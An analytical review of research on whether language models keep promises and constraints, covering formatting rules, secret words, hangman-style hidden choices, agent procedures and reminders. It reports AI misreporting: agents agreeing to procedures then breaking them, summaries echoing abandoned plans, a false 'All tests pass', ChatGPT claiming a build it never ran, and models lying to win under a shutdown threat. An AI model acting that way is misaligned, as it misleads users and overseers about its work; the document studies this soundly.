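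Other models also break rules they are given about manner and procedure. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models detailed instructions on tone, format and scope, then counted violations in their answers to 600 business queries. The totals ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so even the best model averaged more than one violation per query. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total fell slightly, from 1,202 to 1,094. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, did the scoring.

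Studies disagree about which rules fade first. In the experiment with added tasks, models obeyed bans more reliably than rules about closing phrases. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. In Gamage's experiment, a model helps to debug a web application. At its second turn, it reads a file with eight formatting rules and acknowledges them. Between 5 and 25 turns into the conversation, it has to write a detailed report on the incident. The table shows how often the reports obeyed six of the rules at turns 5 and 25, with 30 runs for each figure.

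| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |

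These figures don't support a general rule about prohibitions. Most of the decline in compliance was with the ban on bullet points, and some was with the ban on code blocks, which Mistral followed less well at greater depths. Compliance with the ban on "however" stayed at 90% or more at every depth. Qwen was also bad at ending with the audit tag, which is a requirement rather than a prohibition. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed all the rules almost perfectly.

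How well the model keeps a rule seems to depend more on what it would have written without the rule than on whether the rule forbids or requires something. A model asked for a detailed incident report is very likely to use bullet points and unlikely to write "however". The experiment included no runs without the rules, so it can't confirm this. Earlier replies also act as examples. Each "STATUS:" makes the next one more likely, and each forbidden bullet point probably does the same. Gamage suggests that the model follows the audit tag rule less reliably because the tag leaves no visible trace in the output, but a model that obeys the rule writes the tag in every reply.

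Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, also cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. Across the experiment, the number of tokens in the input predicted failures, and taking the number of turns into account barely improved the prediction.

This experiment comes closer to testing a promise than the others because the models had to acknowledge the rules before starting work. Mistral still went back to bullet points. The acknowledgement may have helped, but there were no runs without it to compare against.

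### Promises to leave something out

Bans on a word are easy to keep, partly because most words are easy to avoid. The em dash is a better test, because ChatGPT used it so often that many readers took it as a sign of AI writing, and it kept appearing after users asked ChatGPT to stop. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would follow this request if users put it in their custom instructions, which ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes Altman calling this a "small-but-happy win".

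OpenAI itself was more cautious, according to heise's *Sam Altman*, and said that ChatGPT was now "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions ruled them out. A model that is better at this can still break many promises. If a model normally wrote one em dash every 100 tokens and the instruction removed 95% of them, about 22% of 500-token replies would still contain at least one, and only about one in twelve conversations with ten such replies would contain none.

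Custom instructions also apply across conversations. By contrast, if a user complains about em dashes in a chat and ChatGPT agrees to stop using them, that promise doesn't apply in the next conversation unless a memory feature carries it over.

Naming the thing to avoid could also backfire, as it does when people try not to think of a white bear. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that an instruction such as "do not mention X" immediately made X more accessible to models. The effect grew when longer or related text followed the instruction, while repetition helped models suppress the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did not consistently find a rebound this strong. In its experiments, a forbidden concept was easier to recover from the hidden states than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than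 one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it. In both papers, the forbidden concept stayed active inside the model, which makes sense because the model needs to represent the concept in order to avoid it.

That activity can affect the text even when the word never appears. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word. A guesser, normally the same model, then saw two stories and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. In another test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

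| Model | Right story, told not to reveal | Right story, told to avoid all associations | Word named, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

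Some of the leaks were blatant. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. Telling Opus not to reveal the word made no measurable difference to the guesser's success rate, which was 78% with that instruction and 78% when the prompt gave Opus a word without mentioning secrecy.

The second column is below 50% because the stronger instruction pushed the stories away from the secret. When told to avoid everything associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. A guesser looking for patience would pick the other story, but anyone who knows about the instruction can reverse the guess. Under the same instruction, at least 10 of Sonnet's 15 stories were about lighthouses, though their secrets were other words. When the secret was "lighthouse",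 Sonnet set the story in a hospital waiting room, which gave the secret away.

Holtzman and West conclude that models can't keep secrets when they write. That is fair for themes, but the stronger instruction did protect the word itself. Across all seven models, guessers named it in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45. The 420 two-story trials per model seem to come from only 15 stories, which make 105 pairs, each shown in both orders and with either word as the target. The trials are therefore much less independent than the significance tests assume. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because two other word lists gave similar results, though the effect was smaller for ordinary nouns, at 60% to 70% for the four models that leaked most.

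Leaks also depend on how many choices the text leaves open. Short jokes didn't reveal the secret, largely because models told the same few jokes regardless of what it was. Opus used one about atoms that "make up everything" for 11 of the 15 secret words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama leaked clearly. A story needs a setting, characters and a plot, and the secret can affect each of these choices when the options are otherwise about equally likely.

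A promise such as "I won't bring up your divorce" can cover only the word "divorce" or the whole subject. The model can almost certainly avoid the word, and software can check that it did. A promise to avoid the subject can't be checked by searching for a single token, because a story about an empty house may break it without using any word that a filter would catch.

### Content that no token can deliver

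Some promises about content fail because they are impossible to keep. In 2025, users noticed that when they asked ChatGPT about the seahorse emoji, it would confirm that the emoji existed, announce it, and then produce a different one. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, doesn't include a seahorse. Futurism describes GPT-5 going through dozens of emoji and quotes it introducing a unicorn as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER". Claude did not do much better, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*. Here the model made the commitment itself, often when users had only asked whether the emoji exists.

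*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reports Brian Huang's explanation of why models write the wrong emoji when they try to produce a seahorse. To write "hello", a model has to build a hidden state close to the list of numbers that represents the token "hello". The last step compares the hidden state with the numbers for every token and gives the best match the highest score. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds a state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No token or series of tokens corresponds to that combination, so the highest score goes to something nearby, such as a fish or a horse. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the model's input. The model can recognise the mistake and try again, but the next attempt fails for the same reason.

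The false belief probably comes from the training data. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who points out that many people also remember a seahorse emoji, and that it's reasonable to guess one exists given how many other sea animals have emoji. Unicode rejected a proposal for one in 2018.

In this case, the model has settled on what it will write, and a probe might well find "seahorse" in its hidden state just before the emoji. Better tracking or a reminder wouldn't help, because the model hasn't lost track of its promise. It can only withdraw the promise, and in some replies it produces dozens of emoji before doing so.

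## Holding to a choice that has not been written down

A model that promises a seahorse emoji has settled on something it can't write. A model that hosts a guessing game may announce "I have thought of a word; start guessing" without having chosen one, even though the announcement commits it to answers that all fit a single word. In the experiments on this problem, a user or an experimenter asks the model to make a secret choice, and sometimes the experimenter also scripts the model's announcement that it has made one.

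Suppose a chatbot opens a game of hangman with five blanks. The user guesses E, A and Y, and the board now reads "-A--Y". The user gives up and asks for the word, and the model reveals "candy". When the user regenerates that reply, the model reveals "party". Both words fit every earlier answer. Guessing P instead of giving up would have helped decide the word, because a "no" would have ruled out "party" and a P in first place would have ruled out "candy".

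In Hangman, an ordinary chat model can fail to keep to the word it chose because it starts each turn from the visible conversation, which contains the blanks and the guesses but not the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning text showed it choosing "GALAXY" in its first turn. When the researchers asked whether there was an A, it reasoned that the word was "JUNGLE" and answered no. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, also claimed to have a word. When challenged, it called this "role-play, not an actual stored state", although the wording of the challenge had invited that admission.

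### What survives between turns

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chatbot could store a secret number. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. Long-term memory features store facts about the user, who can usually inspect them. Servers cache some of the model's internal values for earlier tokens, but these depend only on the text and the weights. The only random step is the software's choice of each token, so a random choice isn't recorded unless the model writes it down. Reasoning text could hold the number, but only if the model writes it there and the product keeps that text for the next turn.

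This argument does not rule out that the hidden states computed from the opening messages favour a particular word and that the model uses those states in later turns. But that word would then be the same in every game with the same opening, as if the host always picked "candy".

### The impossibility argument

Baldelli and colleagues present the problem as a theorem. Let H be the visible conversation so far and x the user's next message. A "public-only" agent draws its reply y from probabilities that depend on nothing else:

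y ~ π(· | H, x).

The game has a rule R(s, H, x) that gives the one correct reply if the secret is s. An agent is consistent if all its replies follow this rule for the same s. The agent preserves secrecy if at least one other candidate still fits H until the rules of the game reveal the answer.

In the example, "candy" and "party" both fit when the user asks for a P. The correct reply is "no" if the secret is "candy" and "first letter" if it is "party". But H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent gives each reply the same probability in both and can't always be correct in both. The agent could avoid this by writing the word into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

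The proof assumes that the agent has only the visible text, that the user can read all of it, and that some question separates the remaining candidates. It also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state this, that two games with identical visible histories can have different secrets. A model that always used "candy" after the same opening would follow the rule for that word without revealing it, and so would satisfy both definitions with no private state. The theorem is too strong as worded, but the proof does rule out a host that chooses freely. The fixed word would be a poor secret, because anyone with access to the same model could start the same game and ask for it.

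A host can even give consistent answers for a whole game without having chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated this with Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host states how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. One simulated host had no number, and answered each guess as if it had just picked one at random from the numbers still possible. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a real number, so a player couldn't tell the two hosts apart.

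Playing this way requires the host to check every earlier answer at each turn, and even occasional lapses can lead to contradictions. A simulated host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

ChatGPT Voice did much worse in five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played on 26 November 2026. In every game, it claimed to have picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh guess. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The researchers' program guessed that number, and ChatGPT replied that just two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, it named one in four games, and each contradicted at least four of its answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten. The sample is small, with all games played in Turkish on one account. Still, if ChatGPT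 normally got through half of such games without contradicting itself, it would fail five in a row only about 3% of the time.

### Forking a conversation

An experimenter can copy a game's conversation and ask a different question in each copy, while a player sees only one continuation. In Baldelli and colleagues' version, a program plays four turns and then makes the copies. In one copy, it asks the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is one of five candidates, a different one each time. All five fit the answers so far, and one of them is the secret the model revealed. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed secret and no to the rest, and if it hasn't given the secret away earlier.

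The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models, with 20 to 235 billion parameters, on hangman and a diagnosis game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| What the model had between turns | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
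| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Visible conversation and retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its earlier reasoning text | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notepad, updated when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notepad, updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The notepad rows are for the simplest method, in which the model rewrites the whole note at each update. Software adds the note to the model's input at every turn without showing it to the user. In one hangman game, the note contained the secret word "planet", the letters guessed and the lives remaining. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, and the accumulated reasoning text was about ten times as long.

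Retrieval memory systems helped little because they store and look up information from the visible conversation. In one example, the notes from one such system, Mem0, included that the user wanted to guess an H and that the word had to be in lowercase, but not the word itself.

The diagnosis scores also reflect problems other than memory. Qwen3 32B often named the illness before anyone asked it to, which counted as a failure whatever memory it had. This probably explains why it passed only 18% of the time even with a notepad it updated every turn. Hangman is a cleaner test of memory, and its results differ greatly depending on whether the model has its choice in private text.

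The models failed in different ways. The smallest one usually denied every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another copy. GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several hangman words. A user who asked about only one word would not see either pattern.

A model may still answer dishonestly when its choice is in the text. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) forked games of twenty questions in which the model had to write its chosen object in every reply, and those replies stayed in its input. With no stakes, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B never denied all the possible objects. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did. The researchers counted only games in which the model denied every object, so they would have missed a model that said yes to two.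 The prompt also warned that denying every object made the game invalid, which may have discouraged such denials in the games without stakes.

### A number, an object and a card trick

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for unwritten choices in three other ways. They call the ability to hold such a choice "latent state persistence".

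In their number game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. A scripted reply announces that it has done so, and the user asks about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" The researchers asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. If the model always has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1:

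P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These models denied nearly every number. This looks normal in a single conversation, because a host who had actually chosen a number would also say no nine times out of ten.

A total near 1 can be a coincidence. Llama 3.1 8B had a total of 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 1.085, but when the researchers changed the range for GPT-4o, its total was 2.18 for three numbers and 0.08 for twenty. With three numbers, it answered yes to each an average of 73% of the time. With two, it answered no to both every time.

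The second test was a version of twenty questions with up to 250 questions, such as whether the secret object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the models not having chosen an object, but their control experiment casts doubt on this. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of objects by weight, size and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the difficulty must therefore have another cause, perhaps making the comparisons.

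The third test was a mental version of a card trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, such as 5, 2, 8, 3, and repeat the list to get 5, 2, 8, 3, 5, 2, 8, 3. Moving the first number to the end gives 2, 8, 3, 5, 2, 8, 3, 5. The model then has to move the first three numbers somewhere into the middle, which leaves a 5 at each end. It sets the first 5 aside and makes further moves and removals designed to leave only the other 5. Finally, the user asks for the remaining number and the one set aside. The two should be the same, whichever four numbers the model started with.

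Without reasoning text, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave matching numbers in 26% of 150 attempts, and most models did so in fewer than 6%. Among reasoning models, o4-mini's numbers matched in 36% of attempts, o3-mini's in 97% and DeepSeek-R1's in 100%. But the replies before the final question were scripted, so the reasoning models could not write down four numbers at the start. They could pick them at the end and work through all the steps at once. A model could also pass by recognising the trick and naming any number twice. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is therefore no evidence that it held numbers from the start, and its total of 0.64 in the number game suggests that it doesn't reliably do so.

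### Whether anything is fixed before the reveal

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't commit to an object. It generates answers that fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects it could still name. Their evidence is that regenerating the final reveal sometimes produces a different object. They note that a hidden monologue, or a coded note in the visible text, would easily solve the problem. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses the same game to teach students how language models work. It compares the model to the players in a party version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which nobody picks an object and one emerges from the answers.

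The host of a guessing game promises that the word won't depend on the questions. A deterministic model doesn't guarantee this. At temperature 0, a given series of questions can lead to only one word, but a different series can lead to a different word. Every deterministic program has a fixed rule like this linking inputs to outputs, so the rule doesn't support the reply that the model has in effect already chosen.

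Others say that the model has a rough plan, meaning that its hidden states already favour some words when it says "Ready". This is a more substantial claim, and a fork can test it:

| View | Many copies asked for the word | Copies asked about different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The word is stored from the start | Same word at any temperature | Yes to that word only |
| Nothing is fixed until the reveal | Different words when chance is involved | Any number of yeses |
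| Determinism fixes the outcome | Same word at temperature 0 | Repeatable answers that may contradict one another |
| The model has a rough plan | A few favourites | More yeses for the favourites, but sometimes several or none |

The results for plain chat rule out a reliably stored word, at least in the models tested, but not a rough plan. In the number game, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations and to no other number in more than 20%. At a temperature of 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations, and its total was 0.985. The model may only treat 7 as a likely answer when someone suggests it, without having favoured it earlier. Its totals for other ranges fit that explanation better than a stored number, although the result at 0.1 looks much like a stored 7 when taken alone.

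Shanahan and colleagues were right that the model need not choose, but they were too optimistic about how consistent its answers would be. If the model reveals something different when its answer is resampled, that shows only that it had no firm choice, not that it never thought of an object, as they conclude. A model that strongly favoured "candy" would still sometimes say "party".

### Keeping a word active while writing another sentence

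The model can hold a word in its hidden states while it writes something else. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He compared their hidden states during the sentence with a pattern that represents aquariums. In every model tested, the match was stronger than for other unrelated words. It was weaker when he told the models not to think about aquariums, but often still stronger than for the other words.

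In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, where the model computes its scores for the next token. The word "aquariums" was therefore active inside the model without pushing the model to write it. The strength of the pattern also varied a lot from token to token.

This doesn't show that a model can carry its own choice from one turn to the next. The experimenter chose the word and put it in the prompt, so the model could look back at it for every token of the sentence. A host that has secretly picked "candy" has no such text to look back at. The experiment also covered only one response.

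Lindsey's earlier experiment with the word "bread" comes closer, because changing Claude's hidden states from before a reply changed what Claude said about that reply a turn later. Later turns can therefore draw on earlier hidden states, as the rough-plan view requires. But the experimenter supplied the word there too. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would let the model choose a word silently, then check whether a probe on its hidden states at "Ready" could predict the word it later revealed, across games with different openings.

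### Whether current products keep earlier reasoning

The impossibility argument applies only if the model loses its private text between turns, and by late 2026 many models no longer do. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's API keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and all Claude Fable models, but deletes it for older models such as Sonnet 4.5. Gemini models from 3.5 Flash onwards also keep earlier reasoning by default, according to Google's *Thought signatures*.

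An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, shows the company's interface discarding the model's reasoning between steps of a conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a newer setting that passes reasoning from earlier turns back to the model. The setting works only with GPT-5.6 and later models, according to *ReasoningContext*, a page from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

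Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its choice there. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning text when Baldelli and colleagues asked it to start a game of hangman. The text can also disappear later. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to most other Claude models, the interface drops Fable's earlier reasoning. Chat apps such as claude.ai may also remove the oldest parts of a long conversation first, which would include a secret chosen at the start.

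These documents describe interfaces for developers, and the apps that most people use may work differently. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation on whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning between turns. Its five failed games suggest that it either doesn't keep its reasoning or hadn't written a number in it. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test newer models that retain their reasoning, but their results suggest that such models could host hangman fairly reliably. A user can get some indication by regenerating the reveal several times. If the word changes, the model was probably not reading it from a private note, but a word that stays the same could come from a note or just be a very likely output.

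## Promises about how work will be done and about work after the reply

A coding agent that writes "I will read each file first" has promised to follow a procedure, and it can keep or break that promise before it hands control back to the user. "I'll remind you tomorrow" commits the model to act after its reply has ended. It can keep this promise only if the product gives it a way to run again, such as a scheduler, and the model then sends the reminder on time.

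A reader can check a promise to write 120 words by counting the words in the reply, but can check a promise about which files an agent will open only in the log of tool calls. The surrounding software adds to this log whenever the agent reads a file or runs a command. The log also shows whether the agent created a promised reminder, since that requires a tool call.

### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

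*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether agents follow procedures they have agreed to. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They were required to open the files one at a time, and usually also promised to do so, but they could instead pass all the files to a batch tool in a single call.

The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the model agreed to the procedure minus the share in which it followed the procedure, according to the log. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions with the default wording but used the batch tool in all ten, so its gap was 100 points. The six models agreed in at least 90% of the 60 sessions with this wording and complied in none.

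The gap is a slightly odd measure because it subtracts one average from another. If a model promised to follow the procedure in half its sessions and broke every promise, but followed it without promising to in the other half, its gap would be zero. The keeping rate, counted only over sessions with a promise, would also be zero, but this would correctly show that the model kept none of its promises.

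The 0% result depends heavily on the wording of the request and holds for all six models only under the default framing. The table shows how often each model followed the procedure under the three other framings.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 60% | 70% |
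| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% |

Three models complied every time when the user mentioned a deadline, even though a deadline ought to encourage shortcuts. The default framing, "check these files", doesn't by itself rule out a batch call, so if the rest of the prompt was no more explicit, some of the failures may have been reasonable readings of a vague request. That wouldn't excuse a model that had just agreed to open the files individually. GPT-4o's result is harder to excuse, because it never complied even when the user explicitly banned batch reading.

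Compliance also varied with the procedure. On average, the models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that asked for an audit trail, but they masked personal data before analysing it in only 4% of sessions that required this. The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of a faster tool can't explain those failures. Shin attributes the difference to training, which rewards detailed, helpful text but not doing steps in a particular order. But a model can keep an audit trail just by writing more, and it may often explain its decisions without being asked. Without a baseline, the 97% may be weak evidence that the instruction had an effect, just as a kept promise to avoid "however" may be weak evidence that the promise did.

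When Shin removed the batch tools, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 75%. Two of the models reached 100%, while Llama reached only 24%. Without a batch tool, reading the files one by one was the obvious way to do the job, so the rise mainly shows that most of the models could follow the procedure. Correcting the agent with a single message mid-session also worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the default framing.

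Shin also presents a theorem that the gap is inevitable. Suppose the training reward depends only on the model's text, while the user also cares about its actions. Two versions of a model that write the same text then get the same reward even if only one follows the procedure, so training doesn't favour the honest one. This is correct, but it doesn't cover training that bases rewards on the results of an agent's actions or on its tool calls. Even where the theorem applies, a model could still keep its promises for other reasons, and the same six models did so under other framings.

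A second theorem is that if two sessions produce identical text, a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which agent followed the procedure. Shin tested this with nine people who read only the agents' text and sorted sessions into three categories. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Random guessing would have got about five right, so the raters seem to have leaned away from calling any session compliant, which is different from having no information. Six language models doing the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time.

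One author ran the experiments, on models from 2024 and 2025, so they need repeating on current agents. They establish that a model's agreement to follow a procedure can be worthless as evidence that it will. But they don't show whether agreeing made any difference, because Shin didn't compare sessions that began with a promise to otherwise identical sessions without one.

### Departing from a plan the agent wrote itself

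Agents also announce procedures that nobody gave them, as in "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed real coding sessions and found that agents skipped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. The mean divergence, which also counts steps done out of order, was 0.357.

These figures could be too low or too high. The typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, and the comparison sorts actions into only six types, so an agent that promised to edit the handler would get credit for editing almost any file. The figures could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because a language model extracted the plans from the agents' text. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found 33 that the agent hadn't stated, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been promised.

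Departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). One likely reason is that many departures were sensible. An agent that plans to edit one file and then finds the fault in another should change its plan. Its original statement was closer to a forecast about the task than to a promise the user was relying on. Skipping a promised test run is more serious, but the measure counts it the same as skipping an unnecessary edit.

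A developer who reads only the agent's final summary probably won't notice the change of plan. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven. To see whether they were closer to the plan or to the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|,

where R is the sequence of actions in the report, P is the plan, L is the log, and LCS counts shared steps in order, as in the divergence formula. If a report describes four actions, of which three fit the plan and two fit the log, its repair score is 0.25.

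When agents followed their plans exactly, the typical score was negative, meaning their reports matched the log better than the plan. The score rose as agents diverged from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and the reports of agents that had strayed furthest tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. Some of this correlation may arise because both measures use the same log, but controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed it. The correlation doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. A model writing a summary has its earlier plan in its input, and the plan is a convenient outline to copy.

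In one report in the sample, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. A user who had been promised a test run would have believed that the agent had kept its word.

### Acting when the moment comes

A promise such as "I'll send the slides once they're approved" adds a delay between the promise and the action. The agent must remember its intention at the right moment, an ability psychologists call prospective memory. It must also notice the approval, send the slides only once, and send nothing if the user has cancelled the request.

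*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent does tasks when they are due, using a simulated week of 80 steps and 81 tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any task is due. The menu of possible actions also contains decoys. The agent sees some information, including the time and new emails, only if it asks. The scenario sets all the tasks, so they are imposed constraints rather than the agent's own promises.

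The score counts correct actions (TP), actions taken when they weren't due (FP) and due actions that the agent missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If three tasks are due and an agent does two of them plus one that isn't due, its F1 is 4/6, or 67%. The table gives averages over eight models, except for premature or mistaken actions, which are totals across all eight.

| Setup | F1 | Actions not due | Tasks from an earlier day completed |
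|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| Agent with a running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Prompts to check for changes, which the agent could switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Prompts to check every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |
| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% |

The paper's summary credits the best score, 65.1%, to an agent using GPT-5.4, but that is the average for all eight models in that setup, and GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1%. Every setup ran once per model on the same simulated week, and only seven tasks carried over from one day to another, so small differences between the setups mean little.

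Agents did worst on tasks whose cue was hidden somewhere other than the clock, such as in an email. No setup completed more than 16.7% of these on average. Frequent prompts to check helped little and led agents to do many things too early. A promise to act when an email arrives is therefore much harder to keep than a promise to act when the user mentions the email.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later gave agents a store of pending intentions, each linked to the messages it came from. At every step, the model chose whether to act on an intention, look for more information or wait. The software removed one-off intentions once the agent had acted on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 52% to 76%, and GPT-4o's from 48% to 70%. The Claude agent, but not the GPT-4o agent, also received feedback on its mistakes after each simulated day.

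The store may not be the main reason for the gains. When Bei and colleagues cleared the pending intentions at each new event, F1 fell by only about two points for the two Claude models they tested. Making the model check whether an action is due probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

In conversations too, the main problem is failing to act on earlier information, not forgetting it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) uses dialogues in which the user mentions something that will matter later, such as a cello in the trunk of a taxi. After unrelated conversation, the user writes "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. GPT-4o gave the right warning more than 90% of the time when its input contained only the two relevant messages, but less than 40% of the time when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long. Even then, it could answer a direct question about the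 earlier remark in at least 98% of cases. So even when a promise is still in its input, a model can fail to act on it because nothing in the latest message points back to it.

In most of these dialogues, the user never asks for a reminder and the model promises nothing. The researchers also tested a version that is closer to a promise, in which the user adds a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget". These are GPT-4.1's results on tasks about the changing state of objects, like the cello:

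| Conversation | No request for a reminder | Request for a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Short, cue alone | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| Short, cue with another request | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| 40,000 tokens, cue alone | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| 40,000 tokens, cue with another request | 13.0% | 40.7% |

The request helps a great deal, so dialogues without one probably understate how well models keep explicit promises. Even with a request, GPT-4.1 missed most of the reminders in long conversations when the user's last message also asked for something else. Formatting rules lapsed similarly when a second task followed the first.

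Models that seldom miss a reminder may also give unnecessary ones. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the right warning in 98.2% of cases with a clear cue and 91.6% of cases with a competing request. But in control dialogues, where the user had already dealt with the problem or it no longer applied, it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time. GPT-4o stayed silent in 82.7% of the controls but missed far more of the real problems. A model that warned about everything would keep every promise to remind, so a high rate of kept promises means little without the rate of false alarms.

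### Promises that nothing can carry out

In both of these benchmarks, the model is run again when the cue arrives. Ordinary chatbots usually run only when the user writes, but users have reported many promises that would require the chatbot to run without a new message.

TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how one of the site's writers asked ChatGPT to turn nine photos of printed tables into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT said its next message would contain a download link. An hour later, it had delivered nothing and estimated that the job would take another "2–3 hours". The next day, it admitted that it couldn't work after a message ended. It added that the question about timing had "paused the build", which was also untrue because no build had been running.

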